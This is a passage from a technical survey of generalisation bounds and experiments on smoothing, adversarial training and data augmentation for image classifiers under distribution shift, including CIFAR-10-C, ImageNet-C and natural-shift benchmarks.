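The 1 comes from the movement of labels, and smoothing cannot remove it. Even when f is constant, the absolute error |f − y| changes by 1 for each unit of movement in y.

Liu and colleagues prove that the basic bound is an equality for the worst distribution if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate, on average, out to infinity. The second, which also covers bounded data, is that the loss rises at its steepest average rate from a point with training data nearby to another point at least a fixed distance away.

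Smoothing near the data does not in general protect against small W₁ shifts, because a shift can move a few inputs to wherever the loss is steep. Suppose all training inputs lie at 0, and the loss is zero up to a distance of 5 and then rises by 1 per unit. The network is then flat around its data. Moving every input by 0.1 is a shift of W₁ = 0.1 and leaves the risk at zero. Moving one input in 10,000 by a distance of 1,000 is also a shift of W₁ = 0.1, but it raises the risk by 0.0001 × 995 = 0.0995. If fewer inputs move further while W₁ stays at 0.1, the increase approaches 0.1, the most the bound allows.

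Other versions of the Wasserstein distance penalise long journeys more. W₂ uses the root mean square distance, and W∞ uses the greatest distance that any mass has to travel. The same loss and the same budget of 0.1 then give very different results:

| Distance | What may be at most 0.1 | Greatest possible rise in risk |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | Average movement | 0.1 |
| W₂ | Root mean square movement | 0.0005 |
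| W∞ | Largest movement | 0 |

Liu and colleagues point out that the W∞ version can reproduce the objective of adversarial training. They also show that, for small W₂ shifts, the rise in loss is close to the size of the shift times the root mean square gradient of the loss at the training data, provided the gradient doesn't change too quickly. So a global Lipschitz limit suits W₁ shifts, a gradient penalty at the data suits small W₂ shifts, and adversarial training suits W∞ shifts. Choosing a smoothing method therefore implicitly assumes one of these kinds of shift.

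Liu and colleagues also quantify what smoothness costs. They fit ReLU networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most K. The gap between the network's worst-case risk and the best achievable one is then at most, up to constant factors,

a sampling error + K^(−α/(d+1)) + ρK,

where d is the number of inputs, α measures how smooth the true function is, and ρ is the size of the shift. Raising K lets the network fit the true function better, which shrinks the middle term, but makes the shift more costly. With d = 1, α = 1 and all constant factors set to 1, the last two terms have their smallest sum at K ≈ 13.6 when ρ = 0.01 and at K ≈ 2.9 when ρ = 0.1. The right amount of smoothing thus depends on the size of the shift, which one often doesn't know during training.

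### From distributions to a finite training set

The basic bound concerns the risk under the whole training distribution, whereas training only involves a finite sample from it. Yi and colleagues start from the sample. They call a model *input-robust* if small perturbations change its loss little on average, even under the worst perturbation of each input:

average over training inputs of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ τ.

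Here r is the radius of the perturbation and τ is the allowed change in loss. The condition is weaker than a Lipschitz limit because the loss can be steep within the ball of radius r, as long as it changes by no more than τ, and is unrestricted outside the ball.

Their Theorem 1 considers all shifted distributions within W∞ distance r of the training distribution. It assumes that the loss lies between 0 and M, and that the model is input-robust at radius 2r. With probability at least 1 − q, the worst shifted risk then differs from the training loss by at most

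τ + M √{ [(2d₀)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 + 2 log(1/q)] / n }.

Here n is the number of training examples, d₀ is the number of values in an input, and D is the greatest ℓ1 distance between two possible inputs. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences across all coordinates.

Here τ is the change in loss from moving each input. The second term resembles one from a standard argument that divides the input space into small cells. If each cell has a diameter of at most r, an input that starts in the same cell as a training example and moves by r ends up at most 2r from that example, which explains the doubled radius. The large power of 2d₀ corresponds to the number of cells, and the square root accounts for cells that received too few or too many training examples by chance.

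The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights. Yi and colleagues count this as an advantage over bounds that grow with model capacity, which can be useless for large networks. But the bound depends heavily on the input.

### Testing the bound on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10 images, d₀ = 3,072. With pixel values between 0 and 1, D can be as large as 3,072, the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. Take r = 8/255, eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Then

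2D/r² + 1 = 6,144 × (255/8)² + 1 = 6,242,401,

and (2d₀) to this power is 6,144^6,242,401, or about 10 to the power 23.6 million. Dividing by the 50,000 training images barely changes the exponent. The square root halves it, so the sampling term is about M times 10 to the power 11.8 million. Since the loss cannot exceed M in the first place, the bound carries no information.

A tighter count of the cells would not solve the problem. Dividing each pixel's range into 32 intervals makes the cells small enough for the argument above and gives 32^3,072 cells, or about 10^4,624. This is far fewer than before, but 50,000 images still leave nearly all of them empty.

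The formula also requires a lot of data in low dimensions. For points in the unit square, d₀ and D are both 2. With r = 0.5, half the side of the square, the power is 4^17, or about 17 billion. With 50,000 training points, the sampling term is then nearly 500 times M.

Theorem 2 extends the result to W₂ shifts, where a few inputs may move far. If the root mean square movement is at most r, the share of inputs that move more than r/τ is at most τ². The theorem therefore requires robustness at the larger radius 2r/τ and adds a term Mτ for the inputs that move further. With r = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the required ℓ2 radius is 10. The sampling term improves because the exponent is now 2τ²D/r² + 1, but on CIFAR-10 the power is still about 10^935. As τ shrinks, the required radius grows, and Yi and colleagues note that the ball eventually covers all possible inputs, which forces the loss to be almost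 constant.

They also state that both bounds become uninformative when the shift is large. Their example is ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. These images are far from photographs when compared pixel by pixel, and a network whose loss stayed stable over such a distance would barely respond to its input.

The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect robust models to do better under small shifts. But it does not predict accuracy on any real dataset, and it cannot explain the size of the gains that Yi and colleagues measured.

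A held-out sample gives a much more useful version of the same result. For any shift within W∞ distance r,

risk under Q ≤ average over P of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(x + δ),

because each shifted input is one of the candidates in the maximum. If the network is fixed before anyone looks at the held-out inputs, the right-hand side is an ordinary average of numbers between 0 and M. With 10,000 such inputs, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of a sample average, puts the true average at most 0.012M above the measured one with 95% confidence. No power of the dimension appears. The difficulty moves to the maximum itself. A gradient search finds a damaging perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so a guarantee needs a proven upper limit on the loss within each ball. The shift must also be small in every single input, which one can rarely check in practice.

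### Does adversarial training reach a robust model?

The bounds apply to any input-robust model, however one obtained it. To connect them to adversarial training, Yi and colleagues prove that a version of the algorithm converges. After T weight updates, its expected worst-case training loss is within

G²Λ/(Tμ²)

of the minimum. G limits the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and Λ combines several constants that describe how quickly the gradients change. The constant μ comes from the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality*, which requires the squared gradient of the worst-case loss to be at least 2μ times its distance from the minimum. The loss may then have a complicated shape, but it has no local minimum or saddle point where training could get stuck above the global minimum.

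The proof also assumes that the loss is *strongly concave* in the perturbation δ, so the search for the worst perturbation has a single maximum to find. This requires the loss at x + δ to lie strictly below the straight-line prediction from the gradient at x. Yi and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for small perturbations.

The assumption fails for logistic regression at any radius. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), the worst perturbation of length 0.1 at the decision boundary raises the loss by 0.281. The gradient predicts 0.25, so the loss lies above its linear approximation. The same happens in a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss, because near almost every input the network computes a linear function plus a constant, and the cross-entropy of such a function curves upwards or stays straight. The assumption therefore excludes the most common kind of classifier. Adversarial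 training may still converge for these classifiers, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

If the worst-case training loss reaches a low value τ, robustness follows without these assumptions. The loss is never negative, so for each input the change |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| is at most the sum of the two losses. Each loss averages at most τ, so the model is input-robust with an allowed change of 2τ. This argument assumes that the label is the same throughout the ball, because adversarial training scores x + δ against the label of x. The guarantee is also weak unless τ is small, since a worst-case training loss of 0.4 only guarantees an average change of at most 0.8.

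Yi and colleagues combine these results to bound the excess risk on shifted data by a term of order 1/√n + 1/T, ignoring logarithmic factors. This rate is less practical than it looks because it treats the dimension, the diameter D and the radius as constants, which hides the enormous number from the CIFAR-10 calculation that multiplies 1/√n.

### Matching several training domains

Some theorems concern the representation itself. In domain generalisation, a model is trained on several source domains and tested on a new domain, with no data from the new domain used in training. A common approach is to train the representation φ so that φ(x) has the same distribution in every source domain, in the hope that it will also have that distribution in the new one.

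Matching the overall distributions can fail when the sources contain different proportions of each class. Suppose cats appear in 90% of one source's pictures and 50% of another's. If φ(x) has the same distribution in both, every head predicts "cat" equally often in both, so its error rates on the two sources add up to at least 40%. Matching the distributions of φ(x) separately for each class is safer. Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, argue that this isn't enough either, because the network can match the sources with an erratic φ. They call this *over-matching*.

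In their example, each input is a single number x. The table below lists the inputs in each source, their labels, and the values of two representations. The second representation is the smoother map |x − 2.5|, the distance from x to 2.5.

| Source | Inputs x | Label | φ(x) of Shui and colleagues | Distance from 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | Positive | x, from 0 to 1 | 2.5 to 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | Negative | x, from 1 to 2 | 1.5 to 0.5 |
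| 2 | 3 to 4 | Negative | x − 2, from 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 to 5 | Positive | 5 − x, from 1 to 0 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

If the inputs are spread evenly over these intervals, each representation has the same distribution in every source within each class. Both also allow zero error if the head predicts "positive" for values of φ below 1, or for distances from 2.5 above 1.5. But φ jumps from 2 to 1 at x = 4.

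If the new domain is source 2 shifted left by 0.2, labels included, negative inputs lie between 2.8 and 3.8 and positive inputs between 3.8 and 4.8. Shui and colleagues give an error of 20% for φ under a shift of this size. Their formula leaves φ undefined between 2 and 3, but extending x − 2 to the left gives the same error, because the head then misclassifies a fifth of each class. If the representation is instead the distance from 2.5, the model classifies all negative inputs correctly, and the error is 10%.

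Any predictor that fits source 2 will make the remaining errors, because the labels of inputs between 3.8 and 4 change from negative in source 2 to positive in the new domain. If the source moves to the right instead and φ continues as 5 − x beyond 5, both maps have an error of 10%, so smoothness gives no advantage.

The advantage on the left comes entirely from the gap between the sources. Joining the two pieces of φ with the straight line 4 − x across the gap also reduces the error to 10%, even though the jump at x = 4 remains. This fits Shui and colleagues' proposed method, which penalises the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of φ at random mixtures of examples from different sources. For instance, an equal mixture of x = 1.5 and x = 3.5 falls at 2.5, in the middle of the gap.

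### A bound with a smoothness term

Shui and colleagues support this penalty with a theorem. It measures differences between distributions by the *total variation distance*, the greatest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For a loss between 0 and 1, averaged equally over the classes, their Theorem 1 states that

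error in the new domain ≤ average source error + κ + αε.

The mismatch κ is the greatest total variation distance between two sources' representations of the same class. The symbol ε, used earlier for a perturbation radius, now stands for the distance between each class's input distribution in the new domain and its distribution in the nearest source. Shui and colleagues allow the representation to be random, so that each input has a distribution of representations. The *Dobrushin coefficient* α, which is meant to capture smoothness, is the greatest total variation distance between these distributions for any two inputs. If α is small, the distributions for different inputs largely overlap, so a change in the inputs has less effect on the representations.

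Ordinary networks, however, compute φ without randomness, so each input has a single representation, and two different representations never overlap, even if they differ only in the sixth decimal place. So α is 1 for every φ that isn't constant. Dividing φ by a million makes its Lipschitz constant a million times smaller but leaves α at 1. In the over-matching example, both maps have zero source error, κ = 0 and α = 1, so the theorem gives the same limit of 20% for both and cannot explain why one does better than the other.

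Total variation distance also gets close to its maximum easily. Photographs and pencil sketches are almost never identical, so ε is close to 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%. The same is true if every input moves only slightly but lands where no training input could occur, even though W₁ would be small.

### Adding noise

For smoothness to matter in this theorem, the representation must be noisy. Suppose that each input's representation is φ(x) plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. For two inputs with φ-values a and b, the total variation distance is exactly

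2Φ(‖a − b‖/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives 0.38 if a and b are σ apart, 0.68 at 2σ and 0.95 at 4σ. The coefficient α is the value for the two inputs whose representations are furthest apart. A smoother φ brings them closer together and lowers α. Rescaling φ is no longer a free trick, because a head that magnifies the signal again also magnifies the noise.

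Their Lemma 2 gives an upper limit on α in terms of the Lipschitz constant of φ, but the formula as printed is wrong. The standard route goes through the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, and gives

total variation distance ≤ √2 · √(1 − exp(−‖a − b‖²/8σ²)).

Shui and colleagues print 8dσ² where the correct term is 8σ², with d the dimension of the representation. For d = 512 and a distance of 4σ, their formula gives an upper limit on α of 0.09, far below the exact value of 0.95. The limit should not depend on d, because one can rotate the axes so that a and b differ in only one coordinate, and the noise in the other 511 then gives no information about which input produced the representation. The corrected formula still shows that α goes to zero as φ becomes flat, but high dimension no longer makes α look small. Shui and colleagues also suggest treating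 an ordinary network as a noisy one with a small variance. With small σ, however, most representations are many standard deviations apart, so α is again close to 1.

A low α also raises the minimum source error, which is a separate term in the bound. If the representations of any two inputs overlap heavily, no head can reliably tell the classes apart. For two classes and a loss that counts errors, the average source error is at least (1 − α)/2, or 31% when α = 0.38. With a shift of ε = 0.2, lowering α from 1 to 0.38 reduces the last term of the bound from 0.2 to 0.08, but the source error adds at least 0.31, for a total of at least 0.39. For a noiseless network that fits its sources perfectly and matches them exactly, the bound is 0.2.

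In general, the right-hand side of the theorem is at least (1 − α)/2 + αε for two classes. When ε is below 1/2, this expression lies between ε and 1/2, so no choice of noise or smoothness brings the bound below ε. A little noise could improve the bound slightly if the source error is substantial. But the theorem gives no general argument for strong smoothing, and no argument at all for smoothing the noiseless networks that people usually train with the Jacobian penalty.

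In a separate argument, Shui and colleagues link smoothness to data augmentation, which adds altered versions of the training examples. For a linear head with weights w, they approximate the loss on the altered examples by the loss at their average representation plus a second term. This term is at most a constant times L²‖w‖² times the variance of the altered inputs, where L is the Lipschitz constant of φ. Rescaling φ and adjusting w to compensate doesn't change this bound, because it contains both L and ‖w‖. The second term is small when φ is smooth and ‖w‖ is moderate, but it is also small when φ is steep only in directions to which the head gives no weight.

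### Smooth, aligned and uninformative

A smooth representation can have the same distribution in both domains and still be useless for predicting the label. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the label depends only on the first coordinate of the input, x₁, and the representation keeps only the second, φ(x) = x₂. The training inputs are spread evenly over a cube. In the new domain, larger values of x₁ are more common, but the labelling rule and the distribution of x₂ stay the same.

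The map φ(x) = x₂ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its values have exactly the same distribution in both domains. But x₂ carries no information about the label. Suppose the probability of label 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−10(x₁ − 0.5))), and the density in the new domain rises from 0.5 at x₁ = 0 to 1.5 at x₁ = 1. A predictor based on x₁ is right 86% of the time in both domains. A head given only x₂ learns that label 1 has probability 50% everywhere, so it can only guess. In the new domain 61% of inputs have label 1, so even with knowledge of that frequency, the best accuracy possible from x₂ is 61%, reached by always answering 1.

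As with the cow on the beach, the representation turns a covariate shift into a concept shift. Given x₂, the probability of label 1 is 50% in training and 61% in the new domain. A poor representation therefore adds to the excess risk in Jiao and colleagues' bound in two separate ways that more training data can't fix: φ loses information, and the rule from φ(x) to the label changes between domains.

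In this extreme case, the problem would be immediately obvious from the 50% error on the training domain. A representation that loses only part of the relevant information is harder to detect, because training accuracy can remain high.

Jiao and colleagues also prove that the rule from φ(x) to the label is the same in the new domain if three conditions hold: φ is *sufficient* in training, the labelling rule for x is fixed, and the new inputs stay within the range that training covers. Sufficient means that once φ(x) is known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. Under these conditions, φ is also sufficient in the new domain. The result doesn't require φ to be smooth, and even a very steep φ can be sufficient. A smooth φ that matches perfectly may still not be sufficient, as with φ(x) = x₂.

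## Does adversarial training help on corrupted and naturally shifted images?

Most experiments on image classifiers under distribution shift use deliberately corrupted photographs. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images under 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-C applies the same corruptions to ImageNet. The corruptions leave the labelling rule unchanged, as the theorems on smoothing require.

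Yi and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a smaller network than ResNet-50, on clean CIFAR-10 images in three ways: standard training, adversarial training at an ℓ2 radius of 1/6, and adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Both adversarial methods searched for the worst perturbation in eight steps. The researchers tested each network on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all 15 corruptions and for seven of them individually.

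| Test images | Standard | Adversarial, ℓ2 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.82 | 94.93 | 93.48 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 57.75 | 71.00 | 73.78 |
| Gaussian noise | 34.75 | 70.39 | 80.18 |
| Pixelation | 42.89 | 79.78 | 85.98 |
| Motion blur | 67.58 | 73.51 | 75.46 |
| JPEG compression | 75.84 | 89.52 | 89.36 |
| Brightness | 90.69 | 89.37 | 88.15 |
| Fog | 67.03 | 51.08 | 41.00 |
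| Contrast | 36.83 | 19.49 | 16.10 |

Both kinds of adversarial training improved accuracy on 12 of the 15 corruptions, with little or no loss of accuracy on clean images. Both lowered accuracy on brightness, fog and contrast. On low-contrast images, the ℓ∞ network did barely better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time with ten classes.

Adversarial training improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a ResNet-18 and measured 57.9% accuracy at the highest severity with standard training, 71.8% with ℓ2 adversarial training and 71.2% with ℓ∞. Averaged over all five severities, the gain is smaller, from 74.6% to 83.4% with ℓ2 and 82.7% with ℓ∞, because lightly corrupted images leave less room for improvement. They chose the perturbation radius by its accuracy on the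 test corruptions, which could overstate the gain, but choosing it on four other corruptions gave the same ℓ2 radius.

Whether the average improves can also depend on how it is calculated. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained a larger network, and its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 77.3% to 81.0%. But its *mean corruption error*, which divides the error on each corruption by a standard network's error on the same corruption and then averages the ratios, was 8% worse than the standard network's. Its error on brightened images rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.6, which outweighs a lot of improvement on corruptions where the standard network already had high error.

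### The ImageNet-C baseline

Yi and colleagues' gains look even larger on ImageNet-C. Standard training averaged 14.97% accuracy over all five severities, compared with 36.26% for ℓ2 and 33.38% for ℓ∞ adversarial training. This time accuracy improved on every corruption, including fog and contrast. But 14.97% is very low for a network that classifies 74.01% of clean images correctly.

Yi and colleagues' accuracies on corrupted images are oddly low. On 12 of the 15 corruptions, their standard network averages 15.9% and their ℓ2 adversarially trained network 37.4%, while Yin and colleagues measured 50.9% for a standard ResNet-50 on the same 12. Brightening the images lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 33.7% for Yi and colleagues' standard network, but only from 76.2% to 69.8% for Yin and colleagues' standard network.

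The comparison isn't exact, because ResNet-50 is a deeper network and Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory instead of loading the published, compressed files, which changes the scores somewhat. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of 35 points. Kireev and colleagues' baseline supports the same conclusion, although their task was easier because they used ImageNet-100, which has only 100 of the 1,000 classes. Their standard ResNet-18 scored 47.5% across all severities and 25.4% at the highest severity.

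The cause of the low baseline is unclear, but the 21-point gain should not count as evidence until someone reproduces it. Kireev and colleagues, using a carefully chosen radius, gained 0.9 points on the corrupted ImageNet-100 images with the ℓ2 norm and 0.2 with ℓ∞. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ℓ∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, again mostly on fog and contrast. For large photographs, the best-supported effect ranges from a slight gain to a substantial loss.

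### How large should the perturbation be?

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the perturbation radius. Yi and colleagues trained networks at 13 ℓ2 radii from about 0.003 to 10.7 and at nine ℓ∞ radii from 1/16 of a brightness step to 16 steps. In every group of corruptions, accuracy first rose with the radius and then fell. They suggest that a small radius makes the network more robust and barely reduces clean accuracy, whereas a large one reduces clean accuracy so much that accuracy on corrupted images falls with it.

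Kireev and colleagues published the numbers for each corruption. These are percentages correct on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities:

| ℓ2 radius | All 15 | Gaussian noise | Frost | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 74.6 | 47.1 | 80.6 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| 0.01 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 86.9 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
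| 1 | 73.7 | 78.4 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 44.0 |

The best radius overall is 0.1, a fifth of the 0.5 common in research on ℓ2 attacks. A smaller radius than usual also worked better for ℓ∞, where 1/255 gave 82.7% and the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly less than standard training. Several earlier papers had tested publicly available networks trained to withstand attacks, and concluded that adversarial training either doesn't improve performance on corrupted images or makes it worse. Kireev and colleagues point out that none of those papers had adjusted the radius.

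Yi and colleagues suggest that fog, brightness and contrast corruptions squeeze pixel values into a narrower range, making a given radius relatively larger, and they recommend a smaller radius for these corruptions. But the table shows that in Kireev and colleagues' experiment, results on fog and contrast got worse even at the smallest nonzero radius, 0.01, and the best radius for both was zero.

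At the highest severity, Gaussian noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by an average ℓ2 distance of 5.3, more than 50 times the training radius of 0.1. The gains therefore occur well outside the region where Yi and colleagues' theorem applies. Kireev and colleagues tentatively explain them by noting that training against the worst direction pushes the nearest decision boundary away, and that earlier work on Gaussian noise suggests this also increases the distance to the boundary in typical directions. A random corruption is unlikely to point straight at the nearest boundary, so it can be much larger than the training radius without causing a misclassification.

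However, distance alone does not predict the damage. At the highest severity, brightening moves an image further than fog does (12.95 against 10.20), yet the standard network handles brightness better. This was one reason Kireev and colleagues developed *relaxed LPIPS adversarial training* (RLAT). LPIPS measures the distance between two images by comparing their hidden representations in a trained network. An exact search within a limited LPIPS distance takes a lot of computation, because every candidate perturbation must correspond to a real image. RLAT drops that requirement and directly perturbs the hidden states at several layers, as well as the input. It reached 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C, 0.7 points above ℓ2 adversarial training.

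### Why noise improves and fog gets worse

Yin and colleagues use frequency to explain the split between corruptions. A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than the images it corrupts. Many kinds of blur also act mainly on fine detail, while fog and loss of contrast mostly change low frequencies.

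Their hypothesis is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and to rely more on low frequencies, which helps when a corruption affects the detail and hurts when it affects the rest. They tested it in several ways:

- They added a single wave of fixed length to test images, one frequency at a time. The standard network made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more robust at high frequencies and less robust at the lowest.
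- They added noise of a fixed length that contained only a chosen band of frequencies. In the lowest band, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one, and at high frequencies the order reversed.
- They put a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network, with no adversarial training at all. Accuracy rose from 57% to 88% on glass blur and from 68% to 74% on shot noise, and fell from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69% on contrast.

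The filter is the most informative test because it produces the same trade-off by a completely different method. It also suggests that part of what adversarial training achieves on these benchmarks has little to do with reducing sensitivity to small changes in general. The model becomes less sensitive to changes along some directions in pixel space and more sensitive along others.

But the explanation fails for fog, a low-frequency corruption. Yin and colleagues built a random "fog noise" with the same average strength as fog at each frequency and trained a network on images with this noise added. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as intended, but on real fog it did worse than the standard network at every severity, with 46% accuracy against 74% at the highest. So matching the frequencies of a corruption isn't enough to protect against it. Yin and colleagues suspect that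 a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not low frequencies, because natural images have so much of their content there.

### Does plain noise do as well?

If adversarial training helps by making models robust to fine detail, adding random noise to the training images might also help, without a search for adversarial perturbations. Kireev and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10-C. Adding noise to every training image raised accuracy to 80.5%, which is lower than with adversarial training, but adding it to only half of the images raised accuracy to 85.0%, which is higher.

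This happens because the network overfits, in a sense, to the amount of noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers almost always has a total length close to 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.8. A network trained only on such images learns to handle noise of that length but learns little about smaller noise. Its loss was lowest at almost exactly the training noise level and higher on cleaner images. Mixing in clean images during training mostly fixes this. Adversarial training avoids the problem because it searches the whole ball of allowed perturbations, not just its surface.

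The comparison gives noise augmentation an advantage, however, because three of the 15 test corruptions are kinds of noise. The last column below shows Kireev and colleagues' results averaged over the other 12.

| Training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | 12 corruptions without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| Penalty on the gradient of the loss | 93.4 | 78.3 | 80.5 |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
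| Gaussian noise on half of the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.9 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 93.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 |
| RLAT | 93.1 | 84.1 | 84.0 |

With the noise corruptions excluded, adversarial training gains about 4 points instead of 9, and adding noise to half of the training images does equally well without searching for adversarial perturbations. The gradient penalty, the most direct smoothing method in the table, gains almost nothing on the remaining corruptions. For very small perturbations, adversarial training, noise and a gradient penalty are nearly equivalent, so the difference must come from perturbations too large for that approximation to hold.

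The ranking is clearer on ImageNet-100, where adding noise to half of the training images gave 55.2% accuracy on the corrupted versions, compared with 48.4% for ℓ2 adversarial training. However, the noise lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.8 points.

Augmentation with varied image transformations does better still. *AugMix* mixes several randomly altered copies of each training image and, in its full version, penalises the network when its predictions for different copies disagree. That penalty is also a form of smoothing, but along directions that people chose because they leave the object recognisable. The full version reached 88.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 59.3% on the corrupted ImageNet-100, while clean accuracy stayed at 95.0% and 88.4% respectively. Adding RLAT raised the corruption scores by 1.0 and 1.8 points. Adversarial training is therefore more useful alongside good augmentation than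 in place of it.

### Adversarial pre-training

Yi and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training helps when it is done during pre-training. They pre-trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, with or without adversarial perturbations, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. With standard fine-tuning, average accuracy was 68.59% without pre-training, 69.69% after standard pre-training, and 70.63% or 70.68% after adversarial pre-training, depending on the perturbation norm. With ℓ2 adversarial fine-tuning, average accuracy was 71.87% after standard pre-training and 73.69% or 73.89% after adversarial pre-training.

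Adversarial pre-training raises accuracy by 1 or 2 points over standard pre-training. In the same results, enlarging the images has a much larger effect. Yi and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels to fit the pre-trained network. For a network with standard training and no pre-training, this change raised accuracy on the corrupted images from 57.75% to 68.59%, a gain of almost 11 points.

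The paper's theorem on pre-training gives little help in judging the result. Its upper bound on the loss includes a term equal to twice the maximum loss times the total variation distance between the two datasets. When the datasets hardly overlap, this term alone exceeds the maximum loss.

### Natural shifts

Corrupted images are easy to make, but it is unclear whether they represent the changes that occur in deployment. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on unmodified photographs from other sources. The test sets included ImageNetV2, which was collected by repeating ImageNet's original process, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

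They found that a model's accuracy on ImageNet predicts its accuracy on the new photographs very well. For ImageNetV2 the fit across standard models is almost perfect. A method that raises ImageNet accuracy will therefore usually raise accuracy on the new set too, with no special robustness involved. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues define two measures:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new set − accuracy expected from the model's ImageNet accuracy,

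relative robustness = accuracy on the new set − accuracy there of the same model without the method.

Suppose a standard network scores 76% on ImageNet and 64% on the new set, and adversarial training changes these scores to 70% and 61%. Standard networks with 70% on ImageNet usually get 58% on the new set, so effective robustness is +3 points. Relative robustness is −3 points because the original network scored 64%, and the original is still the better choice for anyone who wants correct answers on the new set. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) instead divides accuracy on the new set by accuracy on ImageNet, and this ratio is higher for the adversarially trained network here, at 0.87 against 0.84.

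Across the models with a robustness method or extra data, effective robustness to attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation for effective robustness to corruptions was 0.24. The models that did noticeably better on ImageNetV2 had trained on far more data, and their advantage was at most about 2 points.

Taori and colleagues tested models on short runs of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, and counted a model as correct only if it classified every frame in a run correctly. The differences between these frames are about as close as natural data come to small perturbations of an input, so smoothing ought to help most here. Adversarially trained models had effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. But their relative robustness, averaged over ResNet-50 models, was −8.5 and −0.7 points.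 The smoother models were more consistent from frame to frame, but they still misclassified at least one frame in a run more often than standard models did.

ImageNet-R, the set of renditions that Yi and colleagues considered too large a shift for their theory, is an exception. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7. That model also had a modified architecture designed to remove noise from its hidden states, so the credit does not belong to adversarial training alone. When Kireev and colleagues changed only the training, they found no effect on renditions. Their results on ImageNet-100 put clean, corrupted and other shifted images side by side, again in percentages correct:

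| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Hard photographs (ImageNet-A) | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6 | 47.5 | 5.9 | 33.2 | 16.6 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 86.5 | 47.7 | 5.0 | 33.2 | 18.1 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 86.3 | 48.4 | 5.5 | 33.2 | 17.7 |
| RLAT | 86.5 | 48.8 | 6.3 | 33.1 | 17.7 |
| Gaussian noise on half of the images | 83.8 | 55.2 | 5.7 | 32.6 | 18.9 |
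| AugMix, without the penalty | 86.7 | 52.3 | 5.5 | 31.5 | 20.1 |

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 got wrong, so every score in that column is low. Adversarial training gains 1 point or a little more on the stylised images, in which an algorithm has replaced the texture. It barely changes accuracy on the two sets of natural images. Kireev and colleagues picked the radii for their performance on corruptions, so a different radius might have done better on the other sets. But a radius large enough to help noticeably on renditions would probably reduce accuracy on clean images. *Fast PAT*, an earlier method that limits the perturbation by LPIPS, scored 34.6% on renditions, the best of the methods that used neither noise nor extra augmentation, but only 71.5% on clean images.

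### Does the robustness itself survive a shift?

An adversarially trained network is smooth around its training images, but it may not be smooth around images from other distributions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a standard ranking of models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, on test images from the training distribution. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also tests models on attacked images from shifted distributions, and covers 706 models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

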